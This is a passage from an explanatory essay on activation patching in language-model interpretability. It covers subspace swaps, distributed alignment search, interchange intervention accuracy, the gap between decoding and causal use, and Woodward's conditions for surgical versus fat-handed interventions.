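# When activation swaps show that a model uses a concept

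## How an activation swap works

In an activation swap, a researcher runs a neural network on one input and records some of the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replacing the matching numbers with the recorded ones, and measures how the output changes. Most papers call this technique activation patching or an interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

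Swaps are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its parts. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every number inside it exactly, but not what the numbers represent. A swap seems to offer a way to find out. Suppose we copy a few hundred numbers from the network's processing of a sentence about a queen into its processing of a sentence about a king, and the next word changes from "he" to "she". We might then label those numbers "gender". Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about when a swap justifies such a label.

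### States and scores

Given a text, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. It first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (896 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update at every token position and adds it to the vector there. Within each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and a component called the MLP processes each position's vector separately.

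The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the state at that layer and position, written $h$. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) describe the residual stream in *CausalGym* as an information bottleneck, meaning that whatever the input contributes to the output has to be present in some position's state at every layer. Researchers often intervene on the residual stream for this reason.

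After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives that token's probability. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

### One swap from start to finish

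Take the prompts "The king from Paris said that" and "The queen from Paris said that". A competent model favours "he" after the first and "she" after the second. The prompts line up token for token and differ only in the second word, so each position in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. The swap then goes like this:

1. Choose a site, meaning a layer and a token position (or a set of them). Say the output of layer 8 at the word "king".
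2. Run the model on the queen prompt and store the state at the site, $h_s$. This is the source run.
3. Run the model on the king prompt as far as the site, where it computes the state $h_b$. This is the base run.
4. Replace $h_b$ by $h_s$ and let the remaining layers compute from there.
5. Compare the logits with those of the unedited base run.

Step 4 is a whole-state swap. It copies everything at the site and involves no training.

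The usual measure in step 5 is the logit difference, here $z = o_{\text{she}} - o_{\text{he}}$, where $o$ is a logit. Suppose $z$ is −4 on the king prompt, which makes "he" about 55 times as likely as "she", and +5 on the queen prompt. Replacing the whole input moves $z$ by 9. If the swap moves $z$ from −4 to +3, it accounts for 7 of those 9 units.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probabilities because a component's contribution adds to a logit roughly linearly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by anything that raises "he" and "she" equally, such as a component that makes a pronoun likely. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an edit that simply damages the model pushes all answers towards equality. In the example, that would take $z$ from −4 to 0, nearly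 half of the full effect, even though the result contains no information about "queen". They advise also looking at the two logits separately.

The choice of prompts determines what a swap can detect. Both sentences here are in English, mention Paris and end in "said that", so a component that handles only those features has nearly the same state in both runs, and copying it has almost no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as their base. A swap locates the components that handle the landmark if the source is "The Louvre is in", and those that handle the language if the source is "Il Colosseo è dentro".

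The choice of site matters just as much. Attention in these models runs only from left to right, so the state at "The" is identical in both runs and swapping it changes nothing. At the other extreme, copying the states at every position of a layer turns the rest of the base run into the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such a swap changes the logit difference exactly as much as replacing the input does. Informative sites lie in between. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and swapping the state at either word in layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer.

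The result also depends on which run supplies the state and which receives it. Suppose a behaviour needs components A and B together, and one prompt produces the behaviour while the other does not. Copying A from the working run into the failing one does not restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong there. Copying A from the failing run into the working one breaks it. If either component alone is enough, the first copy restores the behaviour and the second does not break it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the first kind of copy as a test of whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the second as a test of whether the state is necessary to maintain it.

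### Swapping part of a state

A whole-state swap at the word "king" carries over everything in which the two states differ. To get at gender in particular, researchers swap less than the whole. They usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept along certain directions in the space of its states. A subspace swap copies only the component of the state along chosen directions:

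$$h_b \;\longrightarrow\; h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The columns of the matrix $P$ are the chosen directions, which are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying $h_s-h_b$ by $P^{\top}$ gives the difference between the two states along each direction, and multiplying the result by $P$ turns those differences back into a vector to add to the base state. If there are as many directions as numbers in the state, $PP^{\top}$ is the identity and the formula gives $h_s$, which is the whole-state swap. With a single direction $d$, the formula becomes $h_b + \big(d\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,d$.

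In a two-dimensional example, let the king state be $h_b = (1, 2)$, the queen state be $h_s = (6, 2)$, and the direction be $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The queen state minus the king state is (5, 0), and the component of this difference along $d$ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3. Adding $3d = (1.8, 2.4)$ to the king state gives (2.8, 4.4).

The edited state's component along $d$ is 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.2, the same as the queen state's (0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2). Its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still 0.4, as in the king state. So the swap has done what it should. But it has also changed the state's second coordinate from 2 to 4.4, although that coordinate was 2 in both runs, and neither prompt produced the vector (2.8, 4.4).

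Why bother with slanted directions when one could swap individual neurons? Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a toy network that answers this. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. The obvious algorithm for the task keeps one variable for each input and joins them with "and". The network has two neurons, whose values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

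$$H_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The network outputs "true" when $H_1 + H_2$ exceeds 1.8. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, setting the first variable to 1 in the algorithm gives "true". Swapping only $H_1$ in the network gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is "false". Swapping along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead raises the sum to 1.88, so the output is "true". The same swap also gives "true" with (1, 0) as the source, matching the algorithm, even though both unedited runs give "false". A direction across both neurons represents the first input, though neither neuron does so alone.

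### Learning the directions, and scoring the result

Researchers can read the right direction off the weights of a toy network, but in a language model they have to search for it. Some methods use only the states, for instance by taking the difference between the average states on "he" and "she" sentences. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the model's output instead.

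DAS starts from a hypothesised algorithm, such as "find the subject's gender, then choose the pronoun". (The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement such an algorithm.) The algorithm determines the correct answer for every swap. For example, with a king base and a queen source, the correct answer is "she". DAS then applies an arbitrary rotation to the state space, swaps the first few rotated coordinates between the runs, rotates back, and lets the model finish. A loss function, typically cross-entropy, measures how much probability the edited run gives to the correct answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights stay frozen. The columns of $P$ are the directions of the swapped coordinates in the final rotation.

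The version for a single direction in CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, shows how little this takes. One task pairs "John walked because" with "Jane walked because". Arora and colleagues drew 200 such pairs, doubled them by exchanging base and source, and trained for 100 steps to minimise

$$-\sum \log p(\text{source answer} \mid \text{base input, after the swap})$$

They then tested the direction on pairs whose sentences were not in the training set. The loss depends only on the output after the swap, so a direction scores well if swapping along it makes "she" probable after "John walked because".

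The researcher still chooses the site and, in the original method, the number of directions. A later variant called Boundless DAS learns that number too.

The standard score for a hypothesis is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The toy network has four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 swaps. Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives the predicted answer in all 16, an IIA of 100%. Swapping the neuron $H_1$, which is the wrong choice, still gives it in 15. Leaving the state unchanged would give it in 12, because the algorithm predicts no change for most combinations. An IIA should therefore be compared with this baseline, which is close to zero on pairs like king and queen, where every swap should flip the pronoun. IIA also depends only on which answer is most likely, so a swap that leaves "she" barely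 ahead counts the same as one that makes it nearly certain.

High scores are common. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm that first tests each pair for equality, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the kings and queens example. It studies how models choose between "he", "she" and "they" for a person already mentioned, and tests three hypotheses: that the model retrieves the pronoun bound to that person, that it repeats the most recent pronoun, or that it falls back on a stereotype about the person's job. At the best layer for each hypothesis, the scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 for Gemma-2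 9B, and 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1 8B.

### Edits that are not swaps

Several other edits to internal states have similar names, and *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) notes that "activation patching" in its broad sense includes some of them. These edits differ from a swap in where the new value comes from.

One of these is adding a mean-difference vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes the common method, in which a researcher collects pairs of prompts, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and averages the difference between their states to get a vector $\delta$. While the model generates text, the researcher changes its state from $h$ to $h + \alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This method uses no source run and adds the same vector for every input.

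The two-dimensional example shows how that differs from a swap. The king state was at 2.2 along $d$ and the queen state at 5.2. Adding $3d$ moves the king state to 5.2, as the swap did. But it also moves a state already at 5.2 to 8.2, whereas a swap from the queen run would leave that state unchanged. Papers sometimes don't clearly distinguish the two because a mean difference can also supply the direction for a true swap, as it does in CausalGym.

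Steering with scaled features also adds a vector to the state, but the vector comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) takes the vector for one feature, multiplies it by the largest activation that the feature reached in training and by a chosen coefficient, and adds the result to the state. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) describes another version, in which the researcher increases the feature's activation inside the autoencoder and replaces the original state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction is imperfect, so this changes more than the feature.

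Ablation removes information from a site instead of replacing it with information from another prompt. Zero ablation sets the chosen numbers to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on something at that site, but the ablation doesn't show what. Ablating a state in "The Colosseum is in" removes any information it held about the landmark, about English and about statements of location. A swap with "The Louvre is in" keeps most of the information other than the landmark fixed, which is the main reason Heimersheim and Nanda recommend swaps over ablations in most situations.

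Mueller and colleagues report a second argument for swaps, which is that swaps set components only to values the model would produce on some input. This is true of the copied state in a whole-state swap, but a subspace swap does not guarantee it, as the vector (2.8, 4.4) showed.

### From the output to the concept

Suppose a subspace swap has worked. The king sentence now continues with "she", the IIA is close to 1, and the directions do equally well on sentences not used in training. Because the output changed as expected for a change of gender, many papers infer that the model uses the concept of gender and that $P$ marks where it does so. "Uses" here roughly means that, on unedited sentences, this part of the state carries the influence of gender to the pronoun.

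Researchers often move explicitly from a successful swap to a claim about a concept. For Arora and colleagues, if an intervention makes the model "behave as if its input was" the source, then the state is causally aligned with the linguistic feature that differs between base and source. Trinley and colleagues write that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory of deep learning, concludes only that the copied state is causally relevant to the behaviour on the tested inputs. Getting from this claim about a state to one about a concept requires a further premise.

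Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that using swaps to locate concepts assumes a swap succeeds if and only if the chosen subspace faithfully represents the concept in the model's own computation. The "if" is plausible because overwriting a direction that carries gender should change the pronoun, though there are exceptions, such as when backup components take over after an edit disturbs the usual ones. Inferring from a successful swap that the direction represents gender requires the "only if", meaning that no other kind of direction could have produced the same "she".

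## What it means for a model to use a concept

"The model uses the concept of gender" can mean several things, and a successful swap supports some of them much better than others. Suppose that swapping one direction of the state has turned "he" into "she" after the king prompt. Researchers draw at least four conclusions from results like this, each stronger than the last:

1. Information: one can decode the concept from the state. A simple classifier that sees only the state predicts the subject's gender, on new sentences, better than guessing would.
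2. Control: editing the state makes the output behave as if the concept had changed. Copying the component from a queen run gives "she", and copying it from a king run gives "he".
3. Natural use: on unedited inputs, the state carries the concept's influence to the output. King and queen sentences lead to different pronouns, and at least part of that difference passes through this direction.
4. Identity: what the state carries is this concept, and not another one that usually goes with it.

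A state can contain information about a concept without affecting the model's later predictions. In "The king from Paris said that", the state at "from" after the last layer is used only to predict the word that follows "from". It may well still contain information about whether the sentence began with a king or a queen, so a classifier could detect the difference. But swapping this state cannot change the pronoun predicted after "that", because the computation at later positions doesn't use it.

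A part of a system may be able to control its behavior without normally doing so. In a driving school's car, the instructor has a second brake pedal, which stops the car just as the driver's pedal does. On a trip when nobody touches it, the second pedal contributes nothing to any of the stops. Neural networks can have similar pathways, which are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output after an edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call these pathways dormant.

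A model can also naturally use a direction that has been given the wrong label. In the king and queen sentences, the subject is also the person mentioned most recently. A direction that represents the gender of the most recently mentioned person, rather than the subject's, would influence the pronoun in every unedited sentence of this kind, and swaps along it would work. A sentence beginning "The king who met the queen said that" could reveal the error, because the king is the subject but the queen is mentioned most recently. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), a study of 14 models, examines a similar risk. Components that seem to respond to moral content might instead respond to normative judgment or to cue words, so the study includes prompts that differ only in the cue word.

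For swaps, control implies information. The base run receives only the copied numbers from the source run, so if the pronoun follows the source's gender, those numbers must carry it. A fixed steering vector, by contrast, can work even if the original state contains nothing about gender. Natural use normally implies control too, except where backup components hide the effect of an edit. Researchers usually want to reason in the other direction, from control to natural use and identity, which is harder to justify.

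### Harding's criteria

Philosophers have long tried to say what makes an internal state a representation of something, and not merely an effect of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many of them accept and turned them into tests for language models. A set of states represents a property if:

1. the states bear information about the property;
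2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. a state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding does not claim that these three conditions are strictly necessary and sufficient, since theories of representation specify them differently, but she suggests that experimenters could treat them roughly that way. She wants all three because representations are supposed to explain behaviour, including mistakes. Suppose that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT stands for the word's part of speech, later layers depend on that state, and the state can be wrong.

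Information is the easiest to test. Harding measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

A classifier that predicts $Z$ from $h$, usually called a probe, puts a lower bound on this quantity, because its expected cross-entropy loss cannot be smaller than $H(Z \mid h)$. If male and female subjects are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the state carries at least 0.8 bits about gender.

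For use, Harding asks what would happen if the state carried less information about the property but were otherwise the same. If the output gets worse in the way one would expect, the system was using the information. Each part of this needs spelling out:

- The state must carry less information as far as the rest of the network is concerned, and nobody knows how the rest of the network decodes it. Harding lets probes stand in for it. An edit has to make every accurate and plausible probe for the property less certain.
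- "Otherwise the same" means that probes for other properties keep giving nearly the same predictions. Take "The man with the children ___ at us", where BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". An edit meant to remove the nouns' number makes the two verbs about equally likely, which looks like evidence that BERT uses number. But if the edit has also scrambled what the state encodes about the sentence's grammatical structure, that could be the real cause.
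- The output has to get worse in a relevant way. If a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%, and the edit makes them 50% each, the lost information was plausibly about number. If the edit leads to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output has changed but the verb is still singular.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers take cases the model gets wrong and reverse the edit, moving the state towards the true value while again leaving other properties alone. They then check whether the output improves. In the waltzes example, shifting the state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

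Mistakes are also a useful test in the pronoun case. Suppose a model continues "The surgeon, a mother of three, said that" with "he". If the direction found by swapping is where the model encodes the subject's gender, its value might be "male" here, and changing it to "female" should make the model produce "she". If the value is already "female", then either the mistake happens later in the network or the pronoun does not depend on this direction. A high IIA on king and queen sentences cannot distinguish these cases, because the model gets all of those sentences right.

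Harding also considers swaps between inputs that differ only in one property. Copying the state from one run into the other changes that property and nothing else only if the source state represents the property correctly and both states represent everything else in the same way. The inputs do not guarantee either condition. Models often respond differently to inputs that look equivalent to people, which is one reason to look inside them. Swaps are also awkward for explaining mistakes. We want to know what BERT would have done if its state had represented "waltzes" correctly, but a swap shows what it would have done with the state from another sentence.

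No experiment can fully test these criteria, because none can check every probe or every other property. Harding accepts this and treats the tests as an ideal that experiments approximate, so evidence for a representation comes in degrees. She suggests training several probes for each property, controlling for the properties that figure in rival explanations, and comparing an edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. An edit may also push a state far from its usual values, or backup mechanisms may cancel its effect, and both problems get worse with more layers between the edit and the output. Harding therefore proposes measuring the effect on each following layer as well as on the final answer.

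Correlated properties are harder to separate. If two properties go together in the training data and no edit can change one without the other, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents. If so, no number of successful swaps would settle the identity claim. Sometimes carefully chosen inputs can avoid this problem. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, separates the style of a moral question (about rules or about consequences) from the verdict (permissive or prohibitive) by testing all four combinations. This yields two directions, each almost unrelated to the other factor. Even so, Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to moral reasoning style, not that they have internalised normative reasoning.

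Other objections are to Harding's choice of conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition and a similar use condition, but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves, so a test for representation need not require that error be possible. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which it says a general theory should avoid. For swaps, this seems more like an advantage, because a swap measures one output on one set of prompts, and a direction that determines pronouns may do nothing when the model translates the same sentence.

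One could also drop the requirement that the model use the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows that machine learning researchers often call any function of the input a representation of it, while many philosophers reserve the word for states that affect behaviour. The paper also distinguishes being useful from being easy to read out, neither of which amounts to use. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. The retina's output contains useful information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes much more processing. A state can even be both useful and readable while nothing downstream depends on it. So someone who says that a model "represents" gender may mean only that gender is decodable, which is fine as long as they don't take it to explain which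 pronoun the model produces.

### What interventions add to decoding

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner illustrate the limits of decoding with a pond. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into the water, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Millière and Buckner therefore hold that standard probing supports only the first of Harding's criteria, and that evidence of use requires changing the model's internal states and observing what happens. The resulting change in behaviour should fit the hypothesis about what the states represent, and should not be one that any disturbance would cause.

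An experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) is close to an activation swap. They trained language models on texts about pouring liquids between beakers. They then took two texts, one in which someone drains the first beaker and one in which someone drains the second. They copied the model's states for the second beaker's description from the second text into the states from the first. No real text produced the combined states, but if the model tracked the contents of each beaker, they should have represented both beakers as empty. The model's continuations were consistent with two empty beakers more often than continuations from either text alone, though not always. The same procedure failed on a network with random weights.

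This is better evidence than a swap that only reproduces the source run's answer. The hypothesis predicted behaviour that neither original run favoured, and the random network showed that the editing procedure alone could not produce the result. Decoding could not have provided either piece of evidence.

Probing and intervention can also give conflicting results. Several teams have studied small networks that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes recovered the state of the board from these networks, and editing the encoded board changed which moves they predicted. But Millière and Buckner report a follow-up by Hazineh and colleagues (2023) in which shallow networks did not use the encoded board causally, while deeper ones did.

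An intervention without a comparison adds much less evidence that a model uses a concept. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds directions for six moral foundations, which are broad categories of moral concern. Removing one direction harms the matching foundation more than the others, by 0.12 at layer 4 and 0.32 at layer 14. However, the paper has no results for random directions. It concludes that the effects are consistent with the model using these directions but do not establish that it does.

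Millière and Buckner are more confident about activation patching. When copying a component's activation restores the right answer, they take this to suggest that the component contains the relevant information and that this information is causally involved in the result. That is hard to dispute for the edited run, but it leaves open whether the component plays the same role on unedited inputs. They partly acknowledge this in their closing warning about "interpretability illusions."

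### Moral framing: information without use

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a large-scale example of the gap between decoding and use. They collected 100 moral dilemmas, half from *Attack on Titan* and half from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. They compared the pretrained version of the model Gemma-3-4B, which has only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant.

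The verdict was the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" in answer to whether the actions were justified. The effect of framing was the verdict on the sympathetic version minus the verdict on the condemning one. Konrad and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the two framings was used from the state at the final token, and always tested them on dilemmas outside the training set.

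| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer (chance is 50%) | 92.0% | 96.5% |
| Mean effect of framing on the verdict, in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas where the sympathetic version scored higher | 51 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

Framing was almost as easy to decode from the pretrained model as from the tuned one, but it had no measurable effect on the pretrained model's verdicts. The narrow interval around the average effect implies that the verdict on a single dilemma typically moved by only about 0.6 logits either way, which rules out large effects in opposite directions that cancel to an average near zero.

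The geometry is consistent with this account. Konrad and colleagues compared the average difference between sympathetic and condemning states with the direction that favours "Yes" over "No". In the pretrained model, the two were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.05. In the tuned model, the cosine rose to 0.31 at layer 25.

Interventions on the tuned model also provide evidence. In the 83 dilemmas where the natural difference in verdicts was large enough to measure, copying the final-token state at layer 20 from the condemning run into the sympathetic run produced 89% of that difference, and copying in the other direction produced 52%. Replacing the outputs of ten selected attention heads with their averages cut the framing effect from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads did not reduce it. Replacing the selected heads' outputs removes information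 that they supply on ordinary inputs, so it gives more direct evidence about natural use than the swaps do.

The abstract says that in the pretrained model, framing "has no causal effect on its judgment". This is true of framing in the text. If changing the framing doesn't change the verdict, no state can be carrying framing's influence to the verdict, and the natural-use claim fails. But the paper gives no swap or ablation results for the pretrained model, so we don't know whether some edit could control the verdict. A whole-state swap at the final token after the last layer could not, because it reproduces the source run's verdict and so would have the same average effect as changing the text, 0.04. A swap at an earlier layer or along selected directions might control it.

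There are other reasons for caution. A model that has only learned to continue text may not treat the prompt as a question about justification, so its preference for "Yes" or "No" may not really be a judgment. It is also unclear what the probes detected. In one dilemma, the sympathetic version is told by the man who destroys most of the world and the condemning version by a boy he kills, so a probe could separate the two by narrator. The framing effect appeared in all ten instruction-tuned models tested, but the comparison with a pretrained model used only one pair of models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some independent support. It compares pretrained and tuned models from several families and concludes that later training rewires moral structure that was already there.

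### Is control all that "use" can mean?

Someone might object that there is no real distinction between control and natural use. We find out whether a system uses a state by changing the state and watching the output, so if the output changes as predicted, there seems to be nothing left to discover. Some definitions in the field come close to this view. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates forming a representation from using it, and defines use by the effect of a specified intervention. James Woodward's account of causation, which Millière and Buckner adopt, also supports the view. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

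But the driving instructor's pedal meets Woodward's definition of a cause of braking, because pressing it would stop the car. Whether it helped to stop the car on a trip when nobody pressed it is a different causal question, which one can test by disconnecting the pedal and repeating the trip. The car would still stop everywhere it did before, but it would fail to stop if the driver's pedal were disconnected instead.

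The equivalent for a network is to hold a component at a constant value while running the network on ordinary sentences. If the pronoun still matches the subject's gender just as often, the model was probably not relying on that component, even if swapping it reliably turns "he" into "she". The test isn't conclusive, because backup components could produce the same result. Still, the claim that a model naturally uses a component makes testable predictions that the claim that swapping it controls the output does not. As the objection says, testing these predictions also requires interventions, and holding a component constant can disturb a network just as a swap can. That is a reason to be careful about which interventions to trust, but the two claims are still different.

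Control is enough for some purposes. An engineer who wants a model to write "she" can edit any direction that has this effect, provided the side effects are tolerable. A lie detector needs more, because it reads the model's states without editing them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to decode from a model's states whether a statement is true, and so to catch the model when its output conflicts with what it "believes". Early probes often picked up features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used more varied data and showed that edits along their directions made models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. This is good evidence of control, but a lie detector also needs the direction to track truth, rather than something like how common a claim is, while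 the model is lying and its states are unedited.

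## Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Distinguishing control from natural use requires experiments that change a network's internal states. If an edit meant to change gender also changes something else that affects the pronoun, a different pronoun is weak evidence that gender made the difference. Philosophers and statisticians studied this problem in other sciences long before researchers swapped activations in language models. The most influential account, Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), defines the conditions an intervention must meet for its result to show that one thing causes another.

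### Woodward's four conditions

Suppose researchers want to know whether anxiety keeps people awake. Anxious people sleep worse on average. Anxiety may disturb their sleep, poor sleep may make them anxious, or a stressful job may cause both. To find out, the researchers give some people a pill that reduces anxiety and see whether they sleep better.

Call the suspected cause X (anxiety), the effect Y (sleep), and the thing the researchers control I (who gets the pill). Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, quotes Woodward's definition in full. Slightly simplified, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

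1. I causes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes. For some values of I, X depends on I alone.
3. I reaches Y only through X. It may affect things that lie on the way from I to X or from X to Y, but it has no other route to Y.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that bypasses X.

An intervention on X is then I taking a value that gives X some definite value.

Condition 2 separates an experiment from an observation. If the pill alone determines how anxious people are, neither their sleep nor their jobs can affect their anxiety. That rules out two of the three explanations, so any remaining association between anxiety and sleep must come from anxiety's effect on sleep. Condition 4 is the reason for assigning the pill by a coin flip. If people with quiet bedrooms were more likely to get the pill, those who took it would sleep better even if anxiety had no effect on sleep.

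All of this fails if the pill also makes people drowsy. The pill then has a second route to sleep, which breaks condition 3, and those who take it will sleep better whether or not anxiety matters. An intervention with such a second route is fat-handed, and one without it is surgical. The term "fat-hand" goes back at least to Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005), which credits it to his colleague Kevin Kelly. The comparison is with a chess player who reaches for one piece and knocks over others.

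Researchers can sometimes correct for a fat-handed intervention. If they can measure drowsiness, they can compare equally drowsy people and check whether the less anxious ones sleep better. But Scheines calls the problem fatal to causal inference when the pill acts on sleep directly, with no intermediate variable to measure.

### Applying the conditions to a swap

Let X be the gender variable that a network supposedly stores at some site, and let Y be the logit difference between "she" and "he". Let I be the swap, with one value for "no edit" and one for each source run a researcher might copy from.

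Copying the queen state into the king run changes the numbers at the site, but it changes X only if those numbers encode gender, which condition 1 assumes. The new pronoun is weak evidence for this assumption, because the edit could also change the pronoun by a route other than X.

A whole-state swap meets condition 2 at its own site, because the new state no longer depends on anything the earlier layers computed from "king". A subspace swap does the same along the chosen directions. However, attention in earlier layers may have copied the subject's gender to later words. The edit then sets only one copy, so it overrides the other causes of gender at this site, but not of the gender that the model as a whole assigns to the subject.

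Adding a steering vector doesn't meet the condition even at its own site, because the resulting state still depends on the original input. Such interventions are called soft, and Weslake (2024) notes in *Exclusion Excluded* that Woodward accepts both hard and soft versions. Scheines shows that when all the relationships are linear, a soft intervention I can still measure X's effect on Y if one divides I's association with Y by I's association with X. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so this method is at best an approximation there.

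Condition 4 is much easier to meet in a network than in medicine. A researcher can run the same network twice on the same prompt, once with the edit and once without, so that everything that bypasses the site starts out identical. Baetu's *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice* describes a weaker requirement as usual in biology, namely that the treated and untreated systems should be alike at the start and that nothing but the treatment should affect them differently. To meet it, biologists may breed genetically identical animals. They also give untreated cells a sham procedure, such as the same pipetting and shaking that other cells get along with a virus, so that the handling can't explain the difference. The equivalent control for a swap is to copy the state from another king sentence, which overwrites the same numbers but should leave the pronoun unchanged.

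Whether a swap meets the remaining condition, condition 3, depends largely on what X is. Suppose X is only a number, the state's component along a direction $d$. A swap along $d$ changes that number and nothing perpendicular to it, so any later change in the network results from changing that number. By Woodward's definition, the component along $d$ causes the pronoun, and the swap is not fat-handed. But the same swap may be fat-handed as an intervention on gender, so problems arise when the researcher calls this component "gender".

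### Three ways to look fat-handed

A swap may copy other features along with gender, open a route to the output that ordinary inputs don't use, or change the numbers that make up the gender variable itself. Researchers could describe each of these as "the swap also changed something else that affects the output", but the three cases call for different responses.

The most familiar problem is that a swap can copy other features along with the intended one. Suppose the base is "The king from Paris said that" and the source is "The nurse from Paris said that". The source sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, but the state at "nurse" carries information about occupation, and a model that relies on stereotypes may predict "she" because of it. A whole-state swap could therefore change the pronoun without copying any information about a particular person's gender. It helps to use better-matched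 prompts, such as a pair with "king" and "queen", which share a rank, or "actor" and "actress", which share an occupation. If matching isn't possible, researchers can measure the other feature and compare swaps that change it equally, as in the case of the drowsy patients.

Subspace swaps are supposed to avoid transferring such features, and they do if the model encodes them in directions perpendicular to the swapped subspace. Otherwise, the swap transfers them in part. Let $e$ be a unit vector that encodes occupation. Moving a state by 3 along $d$ changes its component along $e$ by $3(d\cdot e)$, so if the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, the occupation component changes by 0.9.

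Matching the prompts does nothing against a newly opened route. Take again the king state (1, 2), the queen state (6, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), for which the swap produces the state (2.8, 4.4). Suppose the later layers compute the logit difference as

$$z = 1.8h_1 + 1.5h_2 - 8.8$$

This gives −4 for the king state, +5 for the queen state and +2.84 for the edited state, so the edit makes the model output "she". The first coordinate contributes 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24 of the total change of 6.84, and the second contributes 1.5 × 2.4 = 3.60. Without the second coordinate's contribution, $z$ would be −0.76 and the model would still output "he".

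Yet the second coordinate is 2 in both unedited runs, so it contributes nothing to the natural difference between king and queen sentences. The edit created the difference that changed the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this can happen in real language models.

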